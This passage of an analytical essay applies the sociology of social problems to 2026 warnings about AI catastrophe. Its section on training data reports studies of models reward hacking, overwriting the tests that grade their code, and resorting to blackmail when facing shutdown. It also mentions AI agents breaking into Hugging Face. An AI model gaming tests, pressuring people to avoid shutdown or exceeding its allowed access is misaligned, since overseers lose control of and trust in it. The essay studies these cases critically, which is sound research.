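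Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a more detailed version in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They argue that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that AI can't yet do any of these to humans. AI depends on people for electricity, raw materials and chips. Before it could do without them, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and cable laying, and robots were improving much more slowly than software. Each step would give people a chance to notice and intervene. Until all of this was automated, a superintelligence would have good reason to keep humans alive. Richards and his colleagues don't rule out extinction, but they consider it too unlikely to be a global priority.

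AI's dependence on human workers is a good argument against sudden extinction in the next few years. It is a weaker argument against a machine that could cooperate until factories no longer needed people. It also does little to rule out permanent loss of control, since people could keep power stations running for machines they were unable to switch off. Evidence could help settle these disagreements, because they are about machines and supply chains.

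The typology has no category for such arguments, probably because Ibarra and Kitsuse were looking for replies that work on any subject. Opponents can call a campaigner on any issue hysterical, but an argument about chip factories is useful only in a debate about AI.

### Global warming in the 1990s

The same gap appears in a well-known study of climate politics, *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000). McCright and Dunlap read 224 documents from the 1990s that 14 American conservative think tanks made available on their websites. They sorted the counter-claims by theme and could count a document under more than one theme.

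| Theme | Share of documents | Type they matched it with |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific evidence is highly uncertain | 63% | None |
| Action would harm the economy | 58% | Costs involved |
| Warming is a myth or scare tactic | 18% | Hysteria |
| Warming is a political tool of the Clinton administration | 14% | Insincerity |
| Mainstream climate research is "junk" science | 13% | Insincerity |
| Warming would be beneficial | 13% | None |

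The most common theme was a direct challenge to the evidence, which fits none of the types. Objections about costs and accusations of hysteria and insincerity all reappeared in 2026. McCright and Dunlap found it ironic that the think tanks mocked predictions of doom while predicting that a climate treaty would devastate the economy. This habit reappeared too. Ng warns that one bad law in one American state could stifle AI development "potentially across the globe".

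Of the 224 documents, 166 came from 1997, the year governments negotiated the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. By then, short press releases had largely replaced books. The dismissals of September 2026 also came when politicians were proposing laws, but Coxon's post was so recent that the writers may have been responding to it instead.

The comparison with global warming is limited because the table of AI dismissals is a selection, so it can't show which replies were most common. Climate scientists also had temperature records and a formal process for reviewing the evidence, whereas Hinton himself calls any probability of an AI takeover a wild guess. "The evidence is uncertain" is therefore a fairer reply to claims about AI catastrophe than it was to claims about global warming.

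The opponents also differ from those in the climate debate. Dunlap and Brulle (2020), in *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial*, blame intense opposition, including from industry, for the lack of effective American laws on carbon. The heads of the leading AI companies, however, signed a statement about extinction, and the doubters range from conservative columnists to left-wing critics of big business.

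### Does the charge come with evidence?

Classifying a reply doesn't refute it. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times used the word "hysteria" in its headline about missing children, and the FBI's records supported that description. Michael's "doom loop" is the same type of reply, but he had no such records.

Charges of insincerity vary just as much. In *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, Welborn (2026) reposted an editorial from Issues & Insights that begins with a rule of public relations: "there are no accidents". According to the editorial, somebody must be behind any story that suddenly becomes popular, so the panic over AI "can't be organic". This inference doesn't rely on any facts about Coxon or anyone who might have helped him. The rule is also false. The disappearance of a submersible near the wreck of the Titanic in June 2023 dominated the news for days without needing a publicist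 to arrange it.

The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* makes the same charge with evidence. It relies on the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three groups campaigning for AI regulation reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, through a fund that advises him, for a total of about $5 million. Coxon had also given the story in advance to the Wall Street Journal, which published it 20 minutes before he posted.

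These facts are relevant and checkable. The early article shows that Coxon planned his publicity, although he told Fox News that he had not coordinated with any third party. The reposts are weaker evidence, because campaigners closely follow news about their own subject, and Tallinn funds so much of the field that any three such groups would quite likely share him as a donor. A better test would be to check how quickly the same people repost other warnings and whether groups without Tallinn's money were slower.

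Even proof of coordination wouldn't show insincerity, because sincere people also plan publicity. The Daily Wire suggests that Anthropic wanted regulation to hold back its competitors. But Coxon accused Anthropic by name and said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, which would have applied to Anthropic too. The Daily Wire also concedes that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously whatever the motive for raising them.

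### The same replies from the other side

Those who fear AI catastrophe also dismiss their opponents' claims, such as the claim that regulation would ruin a valuable industry. Ball reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts are this worried. Like a charge of hysteria, the insult disparages a person's mind without answering their argument, and Sanders leaves out the experts who disagree.

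Coxon accused executives of insincerity, saying they hide their fear from the press. His colleagues' posts gave this accusation some support but couldn't prove what executives say in private.

Journalists have also traced the funding behind the industry's campaigns. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* uses company filings to connect Build American AI, a group that promotes the technology, with Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy. The group's legal president used to be a managing director at the consultancy. Like Thayer's list of grants, this kind of evidence can show who is behind a campaign, but not whether the campaigners believe their own arguments.

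Greg Brockman of OpenAI was one of the first donors to Leading the Future, which attacked a New York politician who wanted to regulate AI. A critic could call him a hypocrite for joining Sam Altman in proposing shared limits in November 2026. But he may have changed his mind in the intervening year, or he may prefer limits agreed between companies to state laws, and the donation alone can't show which.

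## Do warnings of AI catastrophe change what gets built?

A warning can have effects whether or not the person giving it is sincere. Warnings of AI catastrophe might advertise the technology, lead worried people to start AI companies, prompt safeguards, or teach AI models how to misbehave. Of these effects, only the safeguards would make a catastrophe less likely.

### Forecasts that affect the future

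Sociologists of expectations study what people achieve by talking about the future. The Expectations Network, which began in 2002, brought these researchers together, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is the editorial for a journal issue on the subject. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe the approach as a move "from looking into the future to looking at the future". They ask how people use a forecast to raise money, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty, rather than whether it will come true. They also point out that most people can list technologies that enthusiasts promised but nobody delivered.

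The Dutch researchers Harro van Lente and Arie Rip showed in the 1990s how a promise can become an obligation. The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies began to plan around his prediction because each expected its rivals to overtake it if it fell behind. The prediction came true for decades, partly because engineers treated it as a deadline.

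Performativity is the power of a description or forecast to change what it describes. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noted that saying "I do" at a wedding is part of getting married, not a report about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to finance. By his test, quoted in Mäki's *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, a model is performative if using it moves prices "towards greater compliance with the model". His best-known case is the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing options (contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price). In the 1970s, traders in Chicago carried sheets of prices calculated with the formula, and market prices moved closer to those prices.

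Using a model can instead undermine its assumptions, which MacKenzie and Bamford call counterperformativity in their paper *Counterperformativity*. In the 1980s, for example, many investors protected themselves with a technique based on the Black–Scholes model, which involved selling shares as prices fell. The model assumed that prices move smoothly, but in October 1987 so many investors sold at once that they helped cause a crash that was practically impossible under the model.

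A warning about AI could likewise make its own prediction more or less accurate. Mäki, however, objects to MacKenzie's use of Austin's idea of performativity, because saying "I do" is part of what makes a couple married, whereas a model changes prices only by causing people to act differently. Warnings also work only by changing what people do, so anyone who says that a warning changed AI needs to show who acted differently because of it.

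### Alarm as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. A critic who writes that a social network can control its users' minds, for example, has accepted what the company tells its advertisers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to AI. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists, who usually have no products to sell other than their books.

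In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that the panic over AI is an inverted moral panic, spread mainly by the heads, chief scientists and investors of the companies that make the product. In an ordinary moral panic, as Stanley Cohen described it, politicians and newspapers condemn some group with little power. When AI companies warn that their technology could destroy civilisation, they also vouch for its power. Their warnings can also support licensing rules that small competitors can't afford, and can excuse ordinary failures. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, talk of "rogue" AI distracted people from a company's poor security.

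In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, makes the milder claim that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, "intentional or not". Customers may reason that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely answer their emails. Serazio was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

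*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future dangers, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they create. Even the nuclear industry did not try this, and always played down the risk of accidents. But this comparison may also count against the argument, because if frightening people were a good way to sell a dangerous technology, an earlier industry would probably have done it.

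### Testing the marketing thesis

These writers mix up three claims that need different evidence. A company *benefits* from a warning if it ends up richer or more powerful than it would have been otherwise. It has a *motive* if its executives give the warning to get that result. Marketing is a *cause* of the public issue only if, without it, there would have been fewer warnings or people would have taken less notice of them. Evidence that a company benefited from a warning doesn't show that its executives gave the warning for that reason, or that marketing helped cause the public issue.

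The thesis predicts that investors should value AI companies more highly after warnings. This is possible, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. A researcher could compare the share prices of companies that warn of catastrophe with those of companies that dismiss it, on the days when a warning made news. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when Coxon resigned, so the researcher would need prices from private share sales, and the data on those are patchy. The growth in investment since 2022 is weak evidence for the thesis because ChatGPT can account for it.

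Customers might also react differently from investors. Calling AI powerful may help sell it, but people who fear catastrophe also say that nobody can reliably control it, which a company would hardly want to advertise. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" and says that companies need people to adopt it in every part of their lives. The more than seventy AI commercials Serazio studied try to make it seem friendly. Their themes include empowerment and efficiency, and they offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies.

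The thesis has two versions, which make different predictions about regulation. If companies want rules that keep out small competitors, they should support strict laws on catastrophic risk. If they want to avoid rules altogether, they should talk about catastrophe but oppose such laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which fits the second version. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed the milder law that followed. Anthropic's position fits the first version, but it is also consistent with sincere concern about the risk.

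Luccioni and LaCroix think that companies use the same alarm to obtain both strict licensing and looser environmental oversight. A company could want both. But if supporting rules and opposing them both count as evidence for the thesis, nothing the companies do could disprove it. Kayser-Bril's version is easier to test, because it implies that talk of extinction should have weakened the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were negotiating in 2023. Kayser-Bril says that Ursula von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of it. However, the European Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no special duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the final law did, so the leading companies ended up with more obligations on that point.

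The thesis is weakest at predicting who speaks. It implies that executives with something to sell should sound the alarm most, and that others have little reason to. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were warning of catastrophe long before anyone had an AI product worth advertising. Yoshua Bengio gives the same warning from a non-profit, and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic before speaking. Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia have sold AI very successfully without warning customers of catastrophe. Luccioni and LaCroix call company leaders the "primary proponents" of the danger, but that description leaves out most of the issue's history before 2023.

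A defender of the marketing thesis can reply that academics started the warnings and executives made them respectable. This is more plausible, since reporters and politicians paid more attention after the heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If it is right, the companies helped the claim spread, but this does not show that they did so to make money.

Private documents would be the best evidence of motive. Lawsuits and leaks uncovered a 1969 memo in which a tobacco executive wrote that doubt was the industry's product. No comparable memo from the AI industry is publicly known. A lawsuit has made many of OpenAI's early emails public, but they support a different explanation of how fear affected the AI industry.

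### Laboratories that began with fear

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought it almost certainly couldn't. If someone was going to build it anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of non-profit, with start-up-like pay for the people working on it. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, with others, that December.

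The founders did consider safety. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. But fear of a rival was at least as important. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship" (The Tech Emails Files). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any mental work a person can. Sutskever added that it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk enough control to become a dictator himself.

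Many of these emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI over its change from a non-profit into a business, a case that a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Because the writers didn't expect the public to read them, the emails are better evidence than a press release, but they are still not neutral. Altman wanted money from Musk, so he had a reason to describe the project in terms of Musk's well-known fears.

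DeepMind also had connections to people who feared AI. Its founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but if he was even partly right, Yudkowsky, a persistent campaigner against superintelligence, helped start two of the companies trying to build it.

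People who left OpenAI in turn founded rivals, and each new company gave the existing ones another reason to hurry. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. They reasoned, much as Altman had in 2015, that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better for careful developers to be among the leaders. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

Van Lente and Rip's account of promises fits warnings about AI well, but the most influential claim was that nobody can stop AI, rather than that it is dangerous. Someone who believes only in the danger might campaign for a ban, but someone who also believes that AI is inevitable has a reason to build it first, and building it makes it harder to stop. The belief in inevitability is therefore a good candidate for a partly self-fulfilling forecast.

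Similar systems would probably have arrived without OpenAI, since Google had plenty of money and its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, but they might have arrived later or stayed inside Google for longer. Fear of catastrophe also sometimes slowed things down. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. One company's caution had little effect once a competitor had gone ahead, as the people who feared a race had predicted.

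### When a warning prevents the harm

Warnings can also become less true because people act on them by taking precautions. Afterwards, a successful warning looks much like a false alarm. In the late 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000, because their software stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, but they may have benefited from repairs to software bought from elsewhere.

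The ozone case is clearer because scientists could measure each step. After governments restricted the gases that destroy ozone, levels of those gases in the air began to fall, and later the ozone layer began to recover. There is evidence that warnings of AI catastrophe led to research, testing and some laws, but there is no way to measure how far these have reduced the danger.

The best evidence that warnings change what gets built is about particular kinds of misbehaviour. After Claude Opus 4 did badly in the blackmail test, Anthropic changed how it trained its models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in that test. People who worried about AI resisting shutdown designed the test, found the behaviour and removed it. They did not prevent a catastrophe, though, and Anthropic says its checks can't rule out catastrophic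 behaviour in other situations.

A safeguard can also speed up AI development. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a method of training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two attempts is better. They wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down, a basic problem in alignment. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT polite and useful, which helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers feared. Whether the method reduced the danger overall depends on how much it sped up AI development and how much it improved people's control over AI systems, and nobody has measured either.

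### Do models learn from the warnings?

The text that language models learn from includes novels about murderous robots, research on deceptive AI and news reports of warnings like Coxon's. If a model learns from this text how AI behaves, it might behave that way itself. Unlike the other mechanisms, this is one that researchers can study in a controlled experiment, by changing the text and retraining the model.

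In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example when a program alters the test used to grade it. The researchers generated one set of documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another that said Claude never did it. Neither set contained examples of how to do it. They trained models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks on which they could score well by cheating.

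In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after the first set and fell to 3.5 percent after the second. One of the smaller models showed no increase. More realistic training afterwards removed almost all of the worst effects, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code, though weaker effects sometimes remained. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on this subject than a model's training data would normally contain.

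Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings), which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds, about 9 percent of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

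The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. They based some scenarios on articles, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. They based others on textbooks to test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant.

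| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, raising the rate at which the model chose the misaligned option by six points in familiar situations and not at all in new ones. A rate of 51 percent is about chance, since a model guessing at random between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time. After the usual training to be a helpful assistant, this model even did better than the one trained on ordinary text. However, some of the harm lasted when the researchers added such documents only near the end of the initial training.

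Filtering had a larger effect, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. This doesn't show that warnings cause the harm, because the filter also removed neutral articles and science fiction. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the differences. They also tested the models by having them choose between two sentences, which is very different from acting in the world.

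The strongest result was that training on text about aligned AI made a model less likely to choose misaligned options. Given a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on this text chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time after all its training, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found something similar in larger models at Anthropic. They trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI characters who behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail in the test fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They think earlier safety training had covered conversations but not situations where the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what ordinary text had taught it about how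 AIs behave in dramatic stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives* reports that Anthropic stated more firmly on X that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish this. Training on good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories had never caused it. Training Claude to advise people who face ethical dilemmas also nearly eliminated the behaviour, but that doesn't show that a shortage of such advice caused it. To identify the source, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without the suspect stories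 and run the same test.

Some people who fear AI catastrophe suggest keeping descriptions of it private. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Hu's experiment, warns that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make AI more likely to cause it. The risk is worth taking seriously for detailed instructions, such as how a model could tell when someone is monitoring its reasoning. But under a general policy of secrecy, other researchers couldn't test or fix dangers they hadn't heard of, and decades of films and novels about dangerous AI would remain in the training data.

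Developers can leave harmful technical details out of the training data without asking anyone to stop publishing them. They can also add examples of AI behaving well, which worked better than filtering in Tice's experiment. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers deceiving people or seizing power and then decides against it, so whoever writes them has to know the warnings.

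## Can the analyst study the claims without taking a side on the facts?

In 1977 Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse asked sociologists to study claims about social problems and leave aside the conditions those claims describe. To find out whether warnings change AI models, researchers had to retrain models and test them. Spector and Kitsuse would have called this research on AI, not on the social problem of AI. In 1985 Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch argued that constructionists kept breaking Spector and Kitsuse's rule, often in the arguments that made their work convincing.

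### "It stayed the same"

Woolgar studied how scientists establish facts and came to social problems almost by accident. In *The Value of Strident Agnosticism* (2022), he recalls arriving at McGill University in 1979 and having to teach a course on the subject while Spector was on leave. He had no idea what such a course should look like. Pawluch, then a graduate student, was his teaching assistant.

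Many constructionist studies, they noticed, had the same four steps:

1. People used to describe a condition in one way and now describe it in another.
2. The condition itself has stayed the same.
3. A change in the condition therefore can't explain the change in the description.
4. The explanation must be social, such as the interests of a profession or a government agency.

Step 2 is the problem, because "it stayed the same" is a claim about the condition. A sociologist who says this is making a claim instead of studying other people's. Woolgar and Pawluch called this "ontological gerrymandering". Ontology is the study of what exists, and gerrymandering means drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party. They said constructionists drew the line between doubtful claims and plain facts wherever it suited their own argument.

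One of their cases was marijuana. Spector and Kitsuse had pointed out that attitudes to the drug changed although, they said, the drug did not. Woolgar now concedes in a note that growers may have made it stronger since the 1970s. The original example was about earlier decades, so this doesn't overturn it. But it shows that the claim that the drug stayed the same can be true of one period and false of the next, and that we can only find out which from evidence about the drug.

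The other case was child abuse. In 1977 the sociologist Stephen Pfohl argued that adults had always beaten children, but that American doctors recognised "child abuse" as a medical problem only in the middle of the twentieth century. Family doctors were too close to the parents to get involved, but paediatric radiologists weren't, and they had a professional interest in finding something important. His account is plausible, but he had to assume that the amount of beating hadn't changed.

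Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?*, adds that the radiologists also had X-rays, which showed lasting injuries that nobody could see before. So the evidence changed even if the beating stayed the same. Step 4 can fail when step 2 is true, because people may have changed their minds after learning something new.

Woolgar and Pawluch were objecting to an inconsistency, not claiming that marijuana had changed or that parents had become more violent. They suspected that no one can explain anything about society without being inconsistent in this way.

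### Strict, less strict and not at all

Some constructionists responded by trying harder to study claims without asserting anything about the conditions those claims describe, an approach called strict constructionism. In 1993, Kitsuse and Peter Ibarra proposed that sociologists concentrate on the language people use, and their list of counterrhetorics was part of that proposal. Miller and Holstein's *Constructing Social Problems*, which shares its title with the 1977 book, presents the revised approach as an answer to Woolgar and Pawluch's most significant questions.

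The list of counterrhetorics also shows a limitation of the strict approach. Emil Michael's "doom loop" and the Los Angeles Times's "hysteria" headline fall into the same category, and a strict constructionist could not use the FBI records that distinguish them.

Joel Best took the opposite approach in "But Seriously, Folks" (1993), which defends what he called contextual constructionism. A contextual constructionist may use evidence about conditions to explain and assess claims. Best argued that every researcher has to assume some facts eventually, and that without them nobody can explain why people make a claim or notice when it departs from reality. Puddephatt points out that this is a practical decision about how to do research and doesn't solve the philosophical problem. The decision is also consistent with Woolgar and Pawluch's suspicion that a convincing study can't avoid gerrymandering.

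*Three Versions of Constructionism and their Reliance on Social Conditions* argues that neither strict nor contextual constructionists can avoid making assumptions about social conditions. Strict constructionists have to refer to those conditions to ground their analyses in evidence. Contextual constructionists gerrymander, which means they treat some claims about conditions as fact while questioning others. "Debunking" constructionists, who set out to show that a claim is false or exaggerated, have to assume that somebody knows the truth.

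By 2019 Pawluch herself accepted that nobody could be perfectly strict. She still defended being as strict as possible, because it keeps researchers out of the political fights they study and stops them from reaching a verdict too soon. Puddephatt's example of gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, supports the second reason. In the 1970s the physicist Joseph Weber said he had detected them, but his critics prevailed and his funding stopped. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute without ruling on it. In 2016 other scientists announced that they had detected gravitational waves with much better equipment. Weber's readings may still have been noise, but anyone who had concluded that nobody would ever detect the waves would have been wrong.

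Jared Del Rosso suggested in 2019 that sociologists compare claims by what connects them to the world. He drew on actor-network theory, associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which instruments, documents and other objects help to produce knowledge alongside people. Puddephatt illustrates this kind of comparison with American elections. Officials who say a count was honest can point to ballots, scanners, volunteers and recount procedures, while someone who alleges fraud may have little of the kind.

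This works quite well for claims about AI. The 96 percent blackmail rate rests on a model, a written scenario and many recorded runs that other researchers can repeat, while a p(doom) of 10 percent may rest only on one person's judgment. But a long chain of evidence can address the wrong question, and the blackmail rate shows little about ordinary use.

### The sociologist as claims-maker

Puddephatt argues that sociologists should admit to being claims-makers. He asks why constructionists treat conditions as uncertain but claims as known. Researchers learn what someone claimed from a recording or a transcript, but speakers misspeak and listeners misunderstand. In his view, recordings and transcripts are in principle no better as evidence of claims than crime statistics are as evidence of crime.

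Puddephatt makes the point with a 2012 article by Pawluch and three colleagues about the term "Stockholm syndrome". They stayed neutral on whether hostages bond with their captors. But they stated as fact that the term came from a Swedish hostage case, and they used newspaper databases to chart how its use spread to battered women and cult members. Puddephatt thinks these factual claims are the best parts of the article.

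He would have analysts stay neutral only about what people seriously dispute. For example, a study of fracking (breaking rock underground to extract oil and gas) in Texas could accept that both fracking and earthquakes had increased, because everyone involved agreed on that. It stayed neutral on whether fracking caused the earthquakes, which scientists hadn't settled.

Under this rule, an analyst could say that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but not whether machines will one day kill everyone, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about that. The rule's weakness is that people can create disputes on purpose. In 1997 conservative think tanks were working hard to make global warming look uncertain, and an analyst who treated every public dispute as genuine would have helped them. The analyst has to consider who disputes a claim and with what evidence, which requires some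 knowledge of the condition.

Woolgar has stopped looking for a solution. He now calls gerrymandering "an unavoidable and omnipresent feature of sociological analysis", because nobody can doubt everything at once. He recommends "strident agnosticism", which means treating no definition of a problem as final and continuing to ask how it could be otherwise. He denies that this avoids politics. When critics say it does nothing about real problems, he replies that conventional sociology has failed to solve any of them.

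That is a good habit for a researcher, but it is less useful to a legislator who has to vote on a bill. If ontological gerrymandering is unavoidable, the practical remedy is to look for it by marking which beliefs a study of a public problem explains and which it simply asserts.

### A review of 81 papers

*AI going rogue?*, a review by Bareis and colleagues, is a good text to try this on. They studied what people have to assume to make an AI catastrophe sound plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic journal databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 publications. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 110, and they dropped another 29 on closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and noted how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what it said about the economic and political conditions for building such systems.

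They found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and infer general ability from success at games and tests. A large share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Numerical risk estimates are very common and differ greatly. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent.

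Almost none of the papers discuss chips, data centres, investment or politics. Bareis and his colleagues name a few exceptions, such as David Thorstad, who thinks rapid self-improvement would run into physical limits and resource shortages.

Much of this criticism is fair. A paper that predicts superintelligence without mentioning electricity has left out something important. But the critics mostly report "many" or "some" rather than counts, so it is hard to tell how common each fault is. The criticism about consciousness also does not apply to the best-known version of the argument, the paperclip maximizer, which needs a goal and great ability but no feelings.

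The table marks what Bareis and his colleagues take apart and what they assert.

| Subject | Their words | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | "narrative of catastrophic AI" | A story to analyse |
| AI catastrophe | "wishful-worries" | A story to analyse |
| Present harms | "the current regulatory need to tackle AI harms" | A fact |
| Companies' motives | they "hype up the AGI narrative to bolster the value of their companies" | A fact |

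They examine the metaphors, drama and use of numbers in papers about catastrophe, but not how people came to see biased policing software or the power of big technology companies as a problem, though campaigners on those issues use the same techniques. They tell readers to ask whether people who draw attention to AI have a financial or political interest in doing so, but not whether the critics have one. Luccioni and LaCroix likewise analyse the fear of extinction as a panic and take companies' motives as known.

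In their defence, Bareis and his colleagues never promised to be neutral. They set out to judge how plausible these futures are, and say openly that nobody can prove or disprove them. Some present harms are also much better documented than a future catastrophe can be. A wrongly arrested man, for example, can show a reporter the court papers. Puddephatt's rule allows them to take such cases as given, but not to assume that present harms deserve priority, because that is what the two sides are arguing about.

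Analysts can also get facts about the claims-makers wrong. Bareis and his colleagues write that ties between J. D. Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy. But Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and Andreessen published a 2023 essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". Puddephatt has this kind of mistake in mind when he says that claims are no easier to know than conditions.

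### The same test on the warnings

People who warn of catastrophe draw a different line between beliefs that need explaining and beliefs that don't. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he treated his colleagues' fear as a natural response to the danger, but he explained their bosses' calm by what the bosses wanted the press to hear. A strict constructionist would try to explain both. Coxon's colleagues had also learned to see AI in a certain way, from books like Nick Bostrom's and from each other, and some executives may be calm because they really think the risk is small.

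Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100 is more careful, because he sets out his premises and defends them. He argues that people will be able to build AI capable of taking over, and that they will build it because of commercial incentives and the difficulty of coordinating. He then argues that some of these systems will have the wrong goals and that taking over would serve those goals. Most debate about such arguments concerns the machines, but the premise about incentives is a claim about society. It depends on companies and governments continuing to behave much as they do now, even as the danger grows.

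This nearly reverses the marijuana argument. Spector and Kitsuse assumed that the condition stayed the same while society changed, whereas Dung assumes that the machines change while society stays largely the same. Neither assumption is absurd, but both need evidence. Governments restricted the gases that destroy ozone after scientists warned them, but the founders of OpenAI responded to their fear of AI by building it.

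### A condition that didn't stay the same

Few people would now say that AI has stayed the same since the warnings began. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, the testing organisation METR reported the length of tasks the best models can complete, using a measure called the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

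In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Because the tasks changed, this isn't exactly a 27-fold improvement, but METR estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's figures are backed by tasks, timings of human workers and recorded results, and they agree with other evidence that models have improved enormously, such as the mathematical results. This support matters because METR studies catastrophic risks, so someone could otherwise call its figures one more claim by people who are already worried.

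The four-step argument therefore fails for AI at step 2. Public concern rose while the systems improved, so nobody can attribute the rise to campaigners, donors or journalists just by assuming that the danger was constant. Josh Hammer came close to making this argument when he cited the speed of the change in public opinion as evidence of a panic. A fast change in opinion is suspicious only if nothing else important has changed.

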